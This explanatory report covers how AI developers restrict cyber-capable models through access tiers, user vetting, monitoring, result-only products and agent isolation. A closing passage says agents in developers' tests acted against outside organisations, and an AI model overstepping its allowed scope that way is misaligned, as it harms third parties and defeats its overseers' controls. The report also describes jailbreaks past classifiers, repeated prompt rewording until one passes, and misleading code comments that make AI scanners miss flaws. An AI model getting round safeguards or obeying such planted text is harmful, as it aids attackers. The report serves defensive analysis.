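| Defense Access | Approved individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, sorting and validating vulnerabilities | Limits on offensive work; activities banned in every tier |
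| Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development, offensive tools | Limits on critical infrastructure and the most severe techniques; activities banned in every tier |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, research into the most severe techniques | Activities banned in every tier |

Even approved users may have permitted work refused or blocked. Anthropic warns of this for all three of its tiers, and OpenAI gave a similar warning about Trusted Access.

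### Lifting classifiers, retraining or withholding a model

The simplest way to build a tier is to remove or loosen the classifiers for approved accounts. Everyone uses the same weights, so the developer does not have to train another model. It can also restore the classifiers for one account without affecting anyone else. Defenders keep all the general abilities of the newest model.

How much this unlocks depends on what the model refuses by itself. Blue made Sol and Astra far more useful for everyday defence but hardly changed their response to requests for exploit chains. Anthropic's tiers use the same method and still reach exploit development, which suggests that its models refuse less of this work once the classifiers allow it. This makes it easy to offer three levels from one model, but the public version depends heavily on its classifiers, because a jailbreak that gets past them reaches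 a model that will mostly comply.

OpenAI used retraining for Red, a method in which the developer trains a separate version to refuse less and can also improve its skills and its respect for limits. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives an early comparison from June, in which GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym and plain GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%. Their scores were much closer on CyberGym, at 85.6% and 81.8%, which tests only whether models can reproduce known flaws. Retraining therefore helped most with building exploits, although fewer refusals may account for part of the gain. The June ExploitGym scores are not comparable with those from November, because OpenAI had moved to a new version of the test by August.

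However, the retrained model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, scored lower than Sol on one test. OpenAI gave both models an open-ended instruction to find flaws in a collection of code that contained at least one known vulnerability, and awarded points for severe findings, a working demonstration and a good report. OpenAI attributes the lower score to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. This is a disadvantage for defence, since a maintainer has to understand a flaw before fixing it.

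Sol also led on ExploitBench and used fewer tokens, but the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns instead of the standard 300. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length, so a limit on turns may lower its score more. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at finding unknown flaws and judging their severity in another internal test, which used current releases of open-source software. A team with Red access may therefore want to use the specialised model to investigate a difficult flaw and the general one to write it up.

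Separate training also takes time. OpenAI released Astra to the public in early September but did not release GPT-6 Cyber until two months later. In the meantime, OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* listed GPT-5.6-Cyber as the model behind the tier. Approved researchers therefore had a model that refused less than the public one but was built on the previous generation.

Withholding a model from general release gives the strongest protection of the three, because attackers cannot jailbreak a model they cannot query. They could still steal accounts or weights, but there are fewer accounts to steal. Anthropic chose this method for Mythos Preview because, as it wrote in June, neither it nor any other developer that it knew of had safeguards strong and precise enough for general release. OpenAI similarly limited access to Sol and the smaller models in its family that month because the US government asked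 it to start with a small group of trusted partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

Restricting the whole model also denies everyone else the abilities that have nothing to do with hacking. For example, a translator or biologist could not use Mythos Preview. That creates pressure to find another solution, and neither restriction lasted long. Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers later in June, and OpenAI made Sol generally available in July.

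Withholding a model also becomes less useful once competitors release similar ones. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. That month, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym, although CyberGym tests reproducing known flaws, which is easier than building exploits, the skill that had worried Anthropic most. OpenAI also restricted access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, but another developer could choose not to restrict a similar model.

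Developers can also combine these methods. GPT-6 Cyber, for example, is a retrained model that OpenAI at first withheld from most of its Red customers. Starting with a small group gives a developer time to find problems before thousands of people have access.

### Drawing a line between finding and exploiting

Blue and Defense Access are meant for people who find and fix flaws, and the higher tiers are meant for people who also exploit them. O'Shei (2026) objects in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that finding a flaw takes "the exact same reasoning" as writing an exploit for it. If so, a line between the two would be arbitrary, and a developer could only allow both or block both.

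The objection is too strong, because exploitation often begins with the reasoning that found the flaw but takes further work. InternetUA reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. Some of the other 776 may be impossible to exploit, but the model understood them well enough to trigger them and still did not produce an attack. With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol built only 166 exploits. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also differed much more in building exploits than in finding flaws.

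A tier that allows help with finding vulnerabilities but not with exploiting them therefore withholds something valuable, but how valuable depends on the user. An expert given a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it may be able to write the exploit alone, while someone with little training could not do so without help from another model. Such a tier should protect better against unskilled attackers than against the well-funded groups that could do the most harm.

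The line between tiers also splits ordinary defensive jobs. OpenAI puts patch validation in Blue and exploit validation in Red, but the most convincing way to check a patch is to run an attack that worked before and see whether it now fails. Anthropic's Defense Access covers validating vulnerabilities, while exploit development starts at the next tier. A defender who could trigger a crash but not develop an exploit could have rated the FreeBSD flaw as far less urgent than it was.

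The lower tiers seem to allow enough exploitation to prove that a flaw is real, but not a complete attack. This is a sensible compromise because a maintainer usually needs a demonstration and rarely needs an exploit that works reliably on other people's machines. The boundary between the two is unclear, though, and the model or a classifier has to decide when a demonstration has become usable in an attack.

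A developer can also separate tiers by target, as Anthropic does with Red Team and Specialized Access. Stricter rules for a power grid than for an online shop make sense because damage to the grid is much worse. But both may run the same version of Linux, and a flaw in shared software does not belong to either tier. Rules about targets work better for later steps, such as sending commands to substation equipment, where the purpose is more obvious. OpenAI's blocks on interfering with industrial equipment can apply at that stage, but by then an attacker may already have had help getting into the network.

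*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) proposes confining offensive agents to audited cyber ranges, which are practice networks built for simulated attacks. Developers would then distil what these agents learn into agents that can only defend. The offensive agents could both find and exploit flaws inside the range, so developers would not need to separate the two abilities there. But a defensive agent that has learned to recognise exploitable flaws in order to repair them can also point them out to an attacker, and retraining might restore much of the offensive skill left out in distillation. A purely defensive agent would probably need limits on its tools and outputs as well as different training.

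## Vetting users and watching what they do

Anthropic and OpenAI admit people to their security tiers mainly based on documents, then monitor what approved accounts do. Documents can establish who applicants are and what work they have done, but they are much weaker evidence of how applicants will use the model or whether a target's owner has agreed to a test. To address these two uncertainties, the developers rely on promises, account security and the threat of withdrawing access.

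### From application to access

Suppose a retailer wants Red Team Access to Claude for its red team, the employees who test its systems by attacking them. Anthropic requires the applicant to be an owner or administrator of the retailer's account. The applicant proves their identity with a passport or similar document, and sometimes a live selfie, and supplies the retailer's legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* names Persona, an outside company, as its partner for the identity checks.

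The retailer then has to show that it does serious security work. It can offer a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (issued after an outside audit of its information security), the cybersecurity section of its annual report, or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. It also names the testing team and its leader, and gives evidence of the team's skill, such as offensive security certifications, published research or a redacted test report. Finally, it confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

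Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The company aims to decide within two weeks, though high demand has made reviews slower. In the meantime, it grants applicants a lower tier of access if they qualify for it. Approved access takes effect only when an administrator assigns it to a particular workspace or role. Only people on the team named in the application can have it.

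Penetration testing firms can qualify with a single proof in the firm's own name, such as an accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident response teams, or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a vulnerability. A CVE credit is good evidence of skill, but a skilled criminal could earn one too. Smaller firms without such a proof need a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about their services and a recent document from client work. The one-year rule slows down setting up a front company, but a patient state agency could wait.

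| Tier | Evidence | Security controls the applicant attests to | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Identity or business verification; a description of the security work | Multi-factor login; access keys for software replaced every seven days | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Business verification; proof of a security programme or testing record | Phishing-resistant login, seven-day keys, company-domain accounts, organisation-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks | Two weeks |
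| Specialized Access | Business verification; authority to test such critical systems; a list of work that Red Team Access does not allow | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection | None |

OpenAI's process is similar, but the company publishes less detail about what counts as proof. Its *Request Daybreak Access* asks for identification and a professional use case, and says these measures will not prevent all misuse. Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue, and they need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Organisations can also apply for Red. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which is unrelated to whether the applicant is honest.

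### Identity, intent and permission

Reviewers can easily confuse who the user is, what the user intends, and whether the target's owner has agreed. For example, a certified tester whose passport and other application documents are all authentic may decide to break into a former employer's network.

| Fact | What the developers check | What they mostly accept on the applicant's word |
|---|---|---|
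| Who the user is | Identity documents, business registration, certifications | That the organisation has run background checks on its staff |
| What the user intends | Past work before approval; patterns of use afterwards | The description of the planned work |
| Whether the target's owner agreed | For Specialized Access, authority to test that type of system | That the owner has authorised each test |

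Target authorisation is the weakest of the three checks. Anthropic's checklist includes an item for in-house and government teams to confirm that their tests are authorised, but no such item for testing firms, although they are the applicants most likely to work on other people's systems. Firms need a separate approval before they use the model for clients, but the listed requirements cover how the service runs and which company officer signs off, not whether the clients have given permission.

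OpenAI allows users to run Daybreak only on systems they own or have explicit authorisation to test, and holds customers legally liable for misuse. The *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, which predates the name Daybreak, sets out these terms. The customer warrants that its application is true, must report any material change, and is responsible for all activity under its approved credentials. If someone uses those credentials in violation of the terms and a third party seeks compensation from OpenAI, the customer must pay, without the usual limits on its liability. Government bodies that cannot legally accept this clause are exempt from it.

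Read literally, the indemnity also covers damage done by someone who steals the credentials. The indemnity gives an established company a strong reason to supervise its staff and protect its accounts, but a front company with no assets has much less to lose.

Website owners already have a better way to prove permission. A company that issues security certificates for websites gives the applicant a random code and asks them to publish it in the domain's settings or at a set address on the site. If the code appears there, the applicant controls the domain. A service that scans private code can ask an administrator to grant it access to the repository. An AI developer could require this kind of proof for every target, and a penetration tester's client could publish the code on the tester's behalf.

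Neither company's published requirements include this. The closest is Anthropic's check on customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider. They have to run a command that proves they administer the cloud account that uses Claude, but that account may be unrelated to the system under attack.

Requiring proof of control would exclude bug bounty hunters and outside researchers, who legitimately study software they don't control. For open-source projects, passing the check proves little, because anyone can copy the code into their own repository and develop an exploit there that works just as well against other people's installations. An intruder who has already taken over a domain could also pass.

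The proof would also have to limit where the agent can connect. Otherwise, a user could verify one domain and then give the agent a different address, or describe a stranger's server as an internal test machine. The check would work best for tests of live websites, with the agent running on the developer's own servers and a network rule limiting its connections to the verified domain.

### Protecting an approved account

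An attacker who cannot pass vetting may try to use the account of someone who has. A physical security key makes this harder because its secret never leaves the device and its response to a login request is valid only for the real website. A user who falls for a fake login page therefore gives the attacker nothing to reuse. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have such a key. It also disables passwords, login codes sent by text or email, and standard email recovery, which would be easier for an attacker to exploit.

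With this protection, a user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns that customers cannot fully automate their use of the service under the hardware-key rule. OpenAI has separate setup requirements for organisations, so these drawbacks probably affect mostly individuals.

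Software usually logs in with an API key, a string of characters that it sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use it, and programmers often leave keys in code by accident. If a company replaces its keys every seven days, a key stolen at a random moment works for three and a half days on average, which is still long enough for an agent to do a lot of damage. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived keys even for Defense Access. It recommends that software prove its identity through the customer's own infrastructure and receive short-lived credentials.

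OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved network addresses, so a thief with a copied API key would also need to send requests through the customer's network. Anthropic's rule on organisation-controlled devices addresses the risk of malware, which can take over a session without the security key if the user has already logged in on the infected computer.

Seat limits reduce the number of people an attacker could deceive or bribe and make unfamiliar names easier for an administrator to notice. Background checks are meant to catch untrustworthy insiders, but they find only people with a recorded history of trouble. Anthropic can enforce some of these rules itself, because its developer console keeps a workspace inactive until settings such as key expiry meet the requirements, but it relies on the organisation to confirm that background checks were done.

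### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Members of a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview without Anthropic's approval on the day the company announced it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this, citing documents it had seen and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that Bloomberg's source provided screenshots and a live demonstration, which are fairly strong evidence that the access was real.

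Fortune (2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an outside contractor, and SiliconANGLE reports that the group used this person's credentials. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group guessed the model's web address. These accounts can all be true if the group used the credentials to enter the contractor's computing environment and then found the model there by guessing its address. In that case, the environment probably had no separate check on who could use the model.

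Checks on the roughly 50 Glasswing partners could not prevent this, because the group got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. A security key stops an outsider who has stolen a password, but it does much less against an employee who willingly shares access. Limiting access to certain devices and network addresses would have been more useful, because the other forum members would have needed a company computer or a route through the company's network.

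Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the supplier's environment or affected its own systems. The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity, so access control failed without any known attack. The incident also casts some doubt on the monitoring, because Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access. This suggests that it learned of the problem from outside, though a company that already knew might use the same words.

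### Resold and shared access

Criminals can also buy access that somebody else obtained. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It explained that attackers were combining widely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This is good evidence that resold access plays a part in real attacks, but the NCSC did not separate it from the use of open models, so its share is unknown.

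Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* identifies fake sign-ups and hijacked accounts as the two main sources of supply. Okta, which sells identity and login software, found sellers offering subscriptions at 70% to 90% off. One organisation faced a bill of nearly $1 million before it stopped the fraud. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* covers an investigation by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, into proxy services that pass customers' requests to Claude. These services keep prices low partly by using stolen credentials and secretly substituting other models.

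Some suppliers in the market specialise in getting past sign-up checks. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* lists account farms, services that provide phone numbers for verification, and brokers who create fake identities. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that Anthropic has begun to ask some new customers for government identification. This should raise the cost of mass sign-ups, but it does not address accounts stolen from genuine customers.

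None of these investigations reports resale of Daybreak Red or Red Team Access. They mostly concern ordinary accounts, where the standard classifiers and refusals still apply. Both companies forbid customers to pass on this less restricted access without permission, and unusual use is easier to spot because few accounts are approved. Attackers still have a strong incentive to steal an account with Red Team Access, since it would be worth far more to them than an ordinary one.

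Reselling access weakens monitoring even when the safeguards stay in place. The attacker in the earlier example needed almost 600 attempts, too many to hide in one account. A reseller with 200 accounts could spread them across accounts, about three in each, mixed with other customers' ordinary coding questions. To spot the attack, the developer would have to connect the requests across accounts, for instance by their wording or the order of the steps.

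Buyers also take risks. Okta points out that a proxy's operator can read every prompt and may leak or sell the data, and that developers may suddenly cut off the accounts behind the service. Some sellers help customers whose accounts have been closed. A ban only interrupts these customers' access, and the developer has to find the replacement account before it can act again.

### The records defenders want to keep private

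A developer has to store requests to connect them across sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same prompt hundreds of times until a version gets through. Each attempt looks like a single odd request, so the developer can recognize the attack only by looking at the attempts together. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has therefore kept prompts to and answers from Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for business customers who previously had zero data retention, which meant that none of their requests or outputs were stored.

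Security teams have unusually good reasons to object to having their prompts recorded. The prompts may contain private source code, maps of internal networks and working exploits for unpatched flaws. Anyone who stole a month of these records would have a list of ways into the customer's systems. Other users of security models also worry about confidential data, but a leak of theirs would rarely help an intruder so directly. Banks and hospitals may also be legally required to restrict who can see the information.

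To limit the risk, Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers read the records, typically after an automated system has flagged something, and records each access in a log the reviewers cannot alter. It deletes the records after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires keeping them. These measures protect mainly against curious or dishonest employees, so the customer still has to trust that nobody will break into Anthropic's storage.

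In April 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the form for the Cyber Verification Program, excluded organisations with zero data retention. The current programme requires retention by default, but organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use every model in the programme for internal work without retention. Anthropic therefore gives some customers looser safeguards while storing none of the records that would reveal misuse over time.

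Only organisations with an exemption can currently use the programme on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude. This reverses the usual rule, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated flags.

Both companies have designed systems that analyse stored records without giving their own staff access to them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes one that keeps the records in the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems check a moving window of recent traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials. They alert the customer to anything they find, and no Anthropic employee has to review it. Anthropic announced the system in September, but its rules for vetted users still refer to general availability as a future event.

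OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, differs in sending the full alert to the customer and only its category and severity to OpenAI, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to act against the account. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's retention policy, a few weeks before Anthropic announced its own alternative. OpenAI now requires Private Safety Processing for projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

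Anthropic's arrangement works well when a thief has stolen an employee's credentials, because the customer wants to know and can investigate. But if the customer is the attacker, the alert goes to the person it should expose. Anthropic offers the system to eligible companies, and the banks and large corporations that helped design it are unlikely to be fronts for criminals, though a dishonest manager who controls the alerts could still hide an internal problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* also notes that customers must provide their own staff to handle the alerts, which would be difficult for a small security team.

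OpenAI's arrangement works better against a malicious customer because OpenAI gets a signal even if the customer ignores it. But a category such as "exploit development" also covers an approved penetration tester's normal work, so OpenAI cannot tell an authorised test from an attack without seeing the content. The customer can voluntarily share records to explain its activity, but an honest customer then has to choose between keeping those records private and keeping its access.

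### Limiting and closing accounts

Developers can respond to suspicious use in steps. OpenAI may slow or block individual requests, send them to a less capable model, or apply the stricter refusals described earlier. In more serious cases, its terms allow it to demand more documents, suspend the account, or end access without a refund. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

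Decisions to grant or remove access are only as accurate as the information behind them. In August 2026, OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue from some individual users after it corrected a technical fault in its verification process. The company apologised and invited them to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI did not explain the fault, but the correction suggests that it had let some accounts through without a proper check. At the time, people who failed verification could not retry or appeal, and support staff could not overrule or explain the result.

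A defender who loses access during an incident may need it back within hours. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which is too slow for an emergency. A quick appeal to a human reviewer would help honest users, but it would also give impostors another chance to persuade someone.

Closing an account stops only further requests. An exploit that the model has already written keeps working on every unpatched machine.

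## Giving users the result without access to the model

Vetting and monitoring are necessary because approved users can prompt the model directly. A developer can instead run the model for customers and give them only the finished result. Engineers have long used a similar arrangement in operating systems, called privilege separation, in which they split a program so that its exposed parts can reach the powerful part only through a narrow, checked interface.

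### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

OpenSSH is a program for logging in to a computer over a network. Its server used to handle every connection with root permissions because a few operations required them, such as signing messages with the computer's secret key. An attacker who found a flaw in the code that processed network messages could therefore take over the computer.

In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) split a server into two parts. The unprivileged part handles all the network traffic and cannot open the computer's files until the user has logged in. The privileged part, called the monitor, checks each request from the unprivileged part against a table of the requests it currently allows. At the start of a connection it allows only two, one for numbers needed to set up encryption and one for a signature. It allows password checks later. If the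 monitor receives a request that it does not allow at that stage, it shuts down.

The unprivileged part can request a signature but never receives the key. An attacker who takes over that part might get one signature, but cannot copy the key to impersonate the computer later.

Provos and colleagues changed only about 2% of the existing code and added roughly 3,000 lines. Two thirds of the code, including outside libraries, then ran without special permissions, and an uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767. The new design limited the damage from several known flaws that had given attackers root's permissions, and from some that nobody had discovered when the team built it. Attackers could still target the interface with malformed requests, so the team kept the number of valid requests small and stressed the need to audit the code that handled them.

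In an AI service, the model corresponds to the secret key and the user to the unprivileged part. The comparison is imperfect, because an OpenSSH request is an entry in a short table, while a request to scan software may include a million lines of text that the model has to interpret. A signature is also useful for only one connection, whereas a description of a flaw is useful against every machine that runs the same software.

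### A scan with Claude Security

Claude Security, Anthropic's service for finding flaws in a company's source code, began scanning with Mythos 5 in August 2026. Anthropic reasoned that direct access carries the most risk because a malicious user can steer the model, while a user who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity for misuse. Customers need an Enterprise plan but, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, don't have to join the Cyber Verification Program.

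Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* describes how the service scans a company's code. An administrator turns the service on and gives it access to the company's code repositories. A user then creates a project with up to eight repositories. Claude reads the code and writes a threat model covering how the software is deployed, who can reach it and which risks the company has accepted. A Mythos model scans the code, and Claude reviews the findings before the user sees them.

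Each finding is a form with set fields, including the flaw's location and severity, how an attacker would exploit it and how to fix it. The user then opens Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write the patch with a model their company can already access. A person has to approve every patch. Claude Security keeps checking new code as programmers add it.

The user never prompts Mythos. Each project has a chat, but it runs on a model the customer chooses from those its organisation allows, so asking the chat for an exploit is no different from asking that model anywhere else.

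The interface is less rigid than OpenSSH's, however. Users can edit the threat model and add documents, and the scan uses both to decide what to report and how to rate it. This is useful because a flaw in a server that anyone on the internet can reach is more urgent than the same flaw in an isolated one. Text written by the user can therefore influence the powerful model, although the scan is still meant to return only findings.

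Anthropic is also working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside their products. A customer might use a repair tool that returns suggested patches but offers no way to request an exploit. Anthropic says it and its partners also check whether the model stays within the intended task, but does not describe these checks.

### Services and products for customers

Membership in the Cyber Verification Program covers only a firm's own security work. Client work needs a separate approval, which applies to a single service or product. Anthropic aims to decide on each application in about a week. A firm that serves customers without this approval can lose its access. The rules depend on how much control the customer has over the model.

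| Offering | What the customer can do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have produced with the model and reviewed | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Use software built on the model, without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Open to applications for Defense Access only, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Use any other product built on the model, such as one that accepts the customer's prompts | Not available |

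In October, Anthropic was accepting applications only for managed services. A scanner counted as a product, and so was not yet eligible, even if customers could only start and configure it.

This caution makes sense because a managed service has a person between the customer and the model. An employee can notice that a customer has asked for a test of someone else's network, or that a report contains more attack detail than the customer needs. A constrained product may deliver output that nobody has reviewed, so the software has to prevent misuse by itself.

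A managed service can let customers benefit from offensive testing without controlling an offensive model. *Unit 42 Defends Organizations Against Next-Gen Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a marketing announcement from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a service in which the company's experts guide Mythos 5 and review its work. The model looks for weaknesses, tests whether an attacker could exploit them and connects them into attack paths. Customers receive the confirmed paths and a list of fixes in order of urgency. The announcement gives no measured results. The experts still need access to the model, so a managed service reduces the number of people who could misuse it but does not remove the need to vet the experts.

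### Releasing only defensive agents

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* proposes keeping offensive agents in cyber ranges and releasing only defensive ones. Developers would test every version of an offensive agent and use the results to decide where it may run. The ranges would contain close copies of real systems and have no connection to the public internet. Logs designed to reveal tampering would record every action.

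Developers would use records of successful attacks to train defensive agents that specialise in detecting, diagnosing and repairing flaws. They would also use the records to write patches, and tests that check whether a flaw has returned.

The paper argues that attackers will automate their work whatever developers forbid, so defenders need an equally capable opponent to practise against. It also argues that access controls fail once models spread, yet its own plan relies on them to keep the offensive agents inside the range. The two positions are compatible if the range only has to contain the agents that one organisation has trained, but it would not restrict agents trained elsewhere.

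The proposal lacks experimental evidence that an agent can become good at repair while remaining poor at attack. The results for Claude Opus 5 are discouraging, because its exploit skill grew without deliberate training. Releasing only the patches and tests would be safer than releasing the agents, because users could not question the agents. But a test for a flaw often triggers it, so the tests can still help an attacker.

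### What patches and findings reveal

An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that a patch repairs. This used to take scarce expertise. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, cite an analysis from 2020 in which attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. The researchers then measured how quickly Anthropic's models could do the work.

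| Test of Claude Mythos Preview | Patches | Flaws triggered | Working exploits | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox's JavaScript engine | 18 | 14 | 8 | First exploit in just under an hour, all eight in about 12 hours |
| Windows kernel, without source code | 21 | 18 | 8 | About $2,000 per exploit |

Patches reach users much more slowly. The Firefox fixes had been public for a median of 19 days before Mozilla released the version that contained them. Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations typically takes seven days to offer a Windows patch to 90% of enrolled devices.

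The Firefox results overstate the immediate danger to users, because Xiao and colleagues tested the JavaScript engine separately from the rest of the browser. An attacker would usually also need to escape the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits gave an ordinary user full control of the system, but the attacker would already need to be able to run programs on the machine.

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on publicly known flaws in 53 open-source projects, giving them only the compiled programs. With safeguards disabled, GPT-5.6 triggered the intended flaw in 88 of 100 tasks and built a working exploit in 20. Claude Opus 5 triggered the flaw in 85 tasks and built an exploit in 6, while Kimi K3 triggered it in 64 and built no exploits. GPT-5.6 took an average of about two hours and $28 per task, or about $140 per working exploit when failed attempts are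 included.

Access to the patch appeared to help agents build exploits. On a set of 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 built two exploits when it had only the vulnerable program and five when it also had the patched one. These numbers are small, but according to the attack records, information from the patch led directly to the exploited flaw in 17 of the 26 successes across all the agents.

After GPT-5.6 exploited 20 programs, Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt them with ordinary protections against memory attacks turned on. The model then succeeded against only two. Chance and technical failures may explain part of the drop, since the model does not solve the same tasks every time.

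A written finding may help an attacker less than a patch does, though the evidence is thin. On 50 tasks, GPT-5.6's exploit rate was 24% without a description of the flaw and 20% with one. But the model already had the patched program to compare, so the test does not show how useful a description would be alone. A Claude Security finding also covers the exploit scenario and its preconditions, which could help an attacker considerably more than a brief description.

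*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose agents found an exploit before the public patch was available, working from only a rough idea of what the security problem concerned. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that removing the technical detail from a finding would not make it harmless.

The danger of sharing a finding depends on who else runs the code. If only one company uses the software and the flaw does not appear elsewhere, the finding can hurt only that company and the people who depend on it. But a finding about a widely used library can help an attacker break into thousands of organisations. Withholding the patch would leave them all exposed, so the practical response is to install patches faster, as it is when a person finds the flaw and writes the patch.

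Giving users only a finished result, like giving them a lower access tier, still withholds much of the help with building an exploit. Opus 4.8 triggered 11 of the 18 Firefox flaws, close to Mythos Preview's 14, but built only two exploits, compared with Mythos Preview's eight. Attackers who take a finding from the stronger model to a weaker one therefore lose the stronger model's help with building an exploit, which is where the two models differ most. This protection will shrink as the models available to attackers improve.

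Companies also have to protect the findings. Claude Security can send them to other software, such as Slack, and users can share a project with the whole organisation. If a project's owner leaves, Anthropic passes the project to another person, who can see its findings even from repositories they don't have permission to open. An intruder who takes over that person's account could get a list of unpatched flaws without using an AI model.

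### Whose code it is and what it contains

Customers may use Claude Security only on code they own and have the right to scan. Anthropic excludes third-party code, including open-source projects that are not part of the customer's own software. This rule addresses the most dangerous findings, but it is hard to enforce because access to a repository does not prove ownership of the code. For example, a dishonest employee could upload source code stolen from a competitor.

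The exception for open-source code in a company's own software is necessary because most companies build on such code, and flaws in it affect them too. But a scanner cannot easily tell a library that a company uses from one that somebody added just to get it scanned. Checking uploads against public projects would identify the library but would not show why it was there. The Enterprise contract and the stored records should deter some customers from doing this, since Anthropic can trace a scan to the organisation that requested it.

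Submitted code can also carry instructions to the model. Programmers write comments in ordinary language, and a model that reads them may follow them as instructions. A customer could use comments to prompt a model that the product was supposed to stop customers from prompting directly, and an outside contributor could use them to hide a flaw from the company that runs the scan.

*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) found that misleading code comments made four AI detectors miss flaws in over 90% of cases. Filtering out the comments, or analysing the code separately without them, helped much more than telling the model to distrust them. Those detectors used older or much smaller models than Mythos 5, so the rate may not apply to Claude Security. The comparison of defences is more useful here because it favours enforcing the boundary outside the model, as OpenSSH does. A product can also reject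 output that does not fit a fixed format, but a field for explaining an attack has to accept free text, which could contain more than the designer intended. The model's sandbox and network access determine what else it could do if misled.

### What a fixed output leaves out

Security research often depends on follow-up questions. In the FreeBSD case, only an attempt to build the exploit showed that a standard protection did not apply. A Claude Security customer who doubts such a finding can discuss it with another model or correct the threat model, but cannot direct Mythos to try the attack. To do that, the customer has to apply for direct access to Mythos or hire a firm that has it.

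Customers also depend on whoever designed the product. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examined 12 open-source scanning tools and identified 13 points where the software around the model could lose a real flaw. Six of the tools discarded the same test file before it reached the model, and five of those six did not notify the user. An empty report could therefore mean that the code is clean, that the model missed a flaw, or that the model never received the relevant file.

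Evron does not estimate how often this happens in practice, and Claude Security was not among the tools he examined. He found the problems by reading the tools' source code, which customers of a hosted service usually cannot do. They can instead plant known flaws in their own code and see whether the scanner reports them. One test would not be enough, because Anthropic warns that two scans of the same code can return different results.

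Red teaming fits this arrangement worst. A tester might find a password on one machine, use it to enter another and discover there that the original plan will not work. No designer can list the useful requests in advance, and a product flexible enough to accept them all would amount to direct access to the model. Anthropic limits constrained products to Defense Access, which does not cover penetration testing. An organisation that wants an AI-assisted attack on its own network therefore needs either to get Red Team Access for its staff or to hire an outside firm.

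## Isolating the agent from networks, credentials and tools

A red team with direct access to a model usually runs it as an agent, which can execute commands and connect to other machines. Isolation limits what those commands can affect. Because firewalls and account permissions enforce them, these limits can hold even when the model misreads or ignores its instructions, but they can also fail. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that agents in their tests had acted against outside organisations.

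### A penetration test inside the limits

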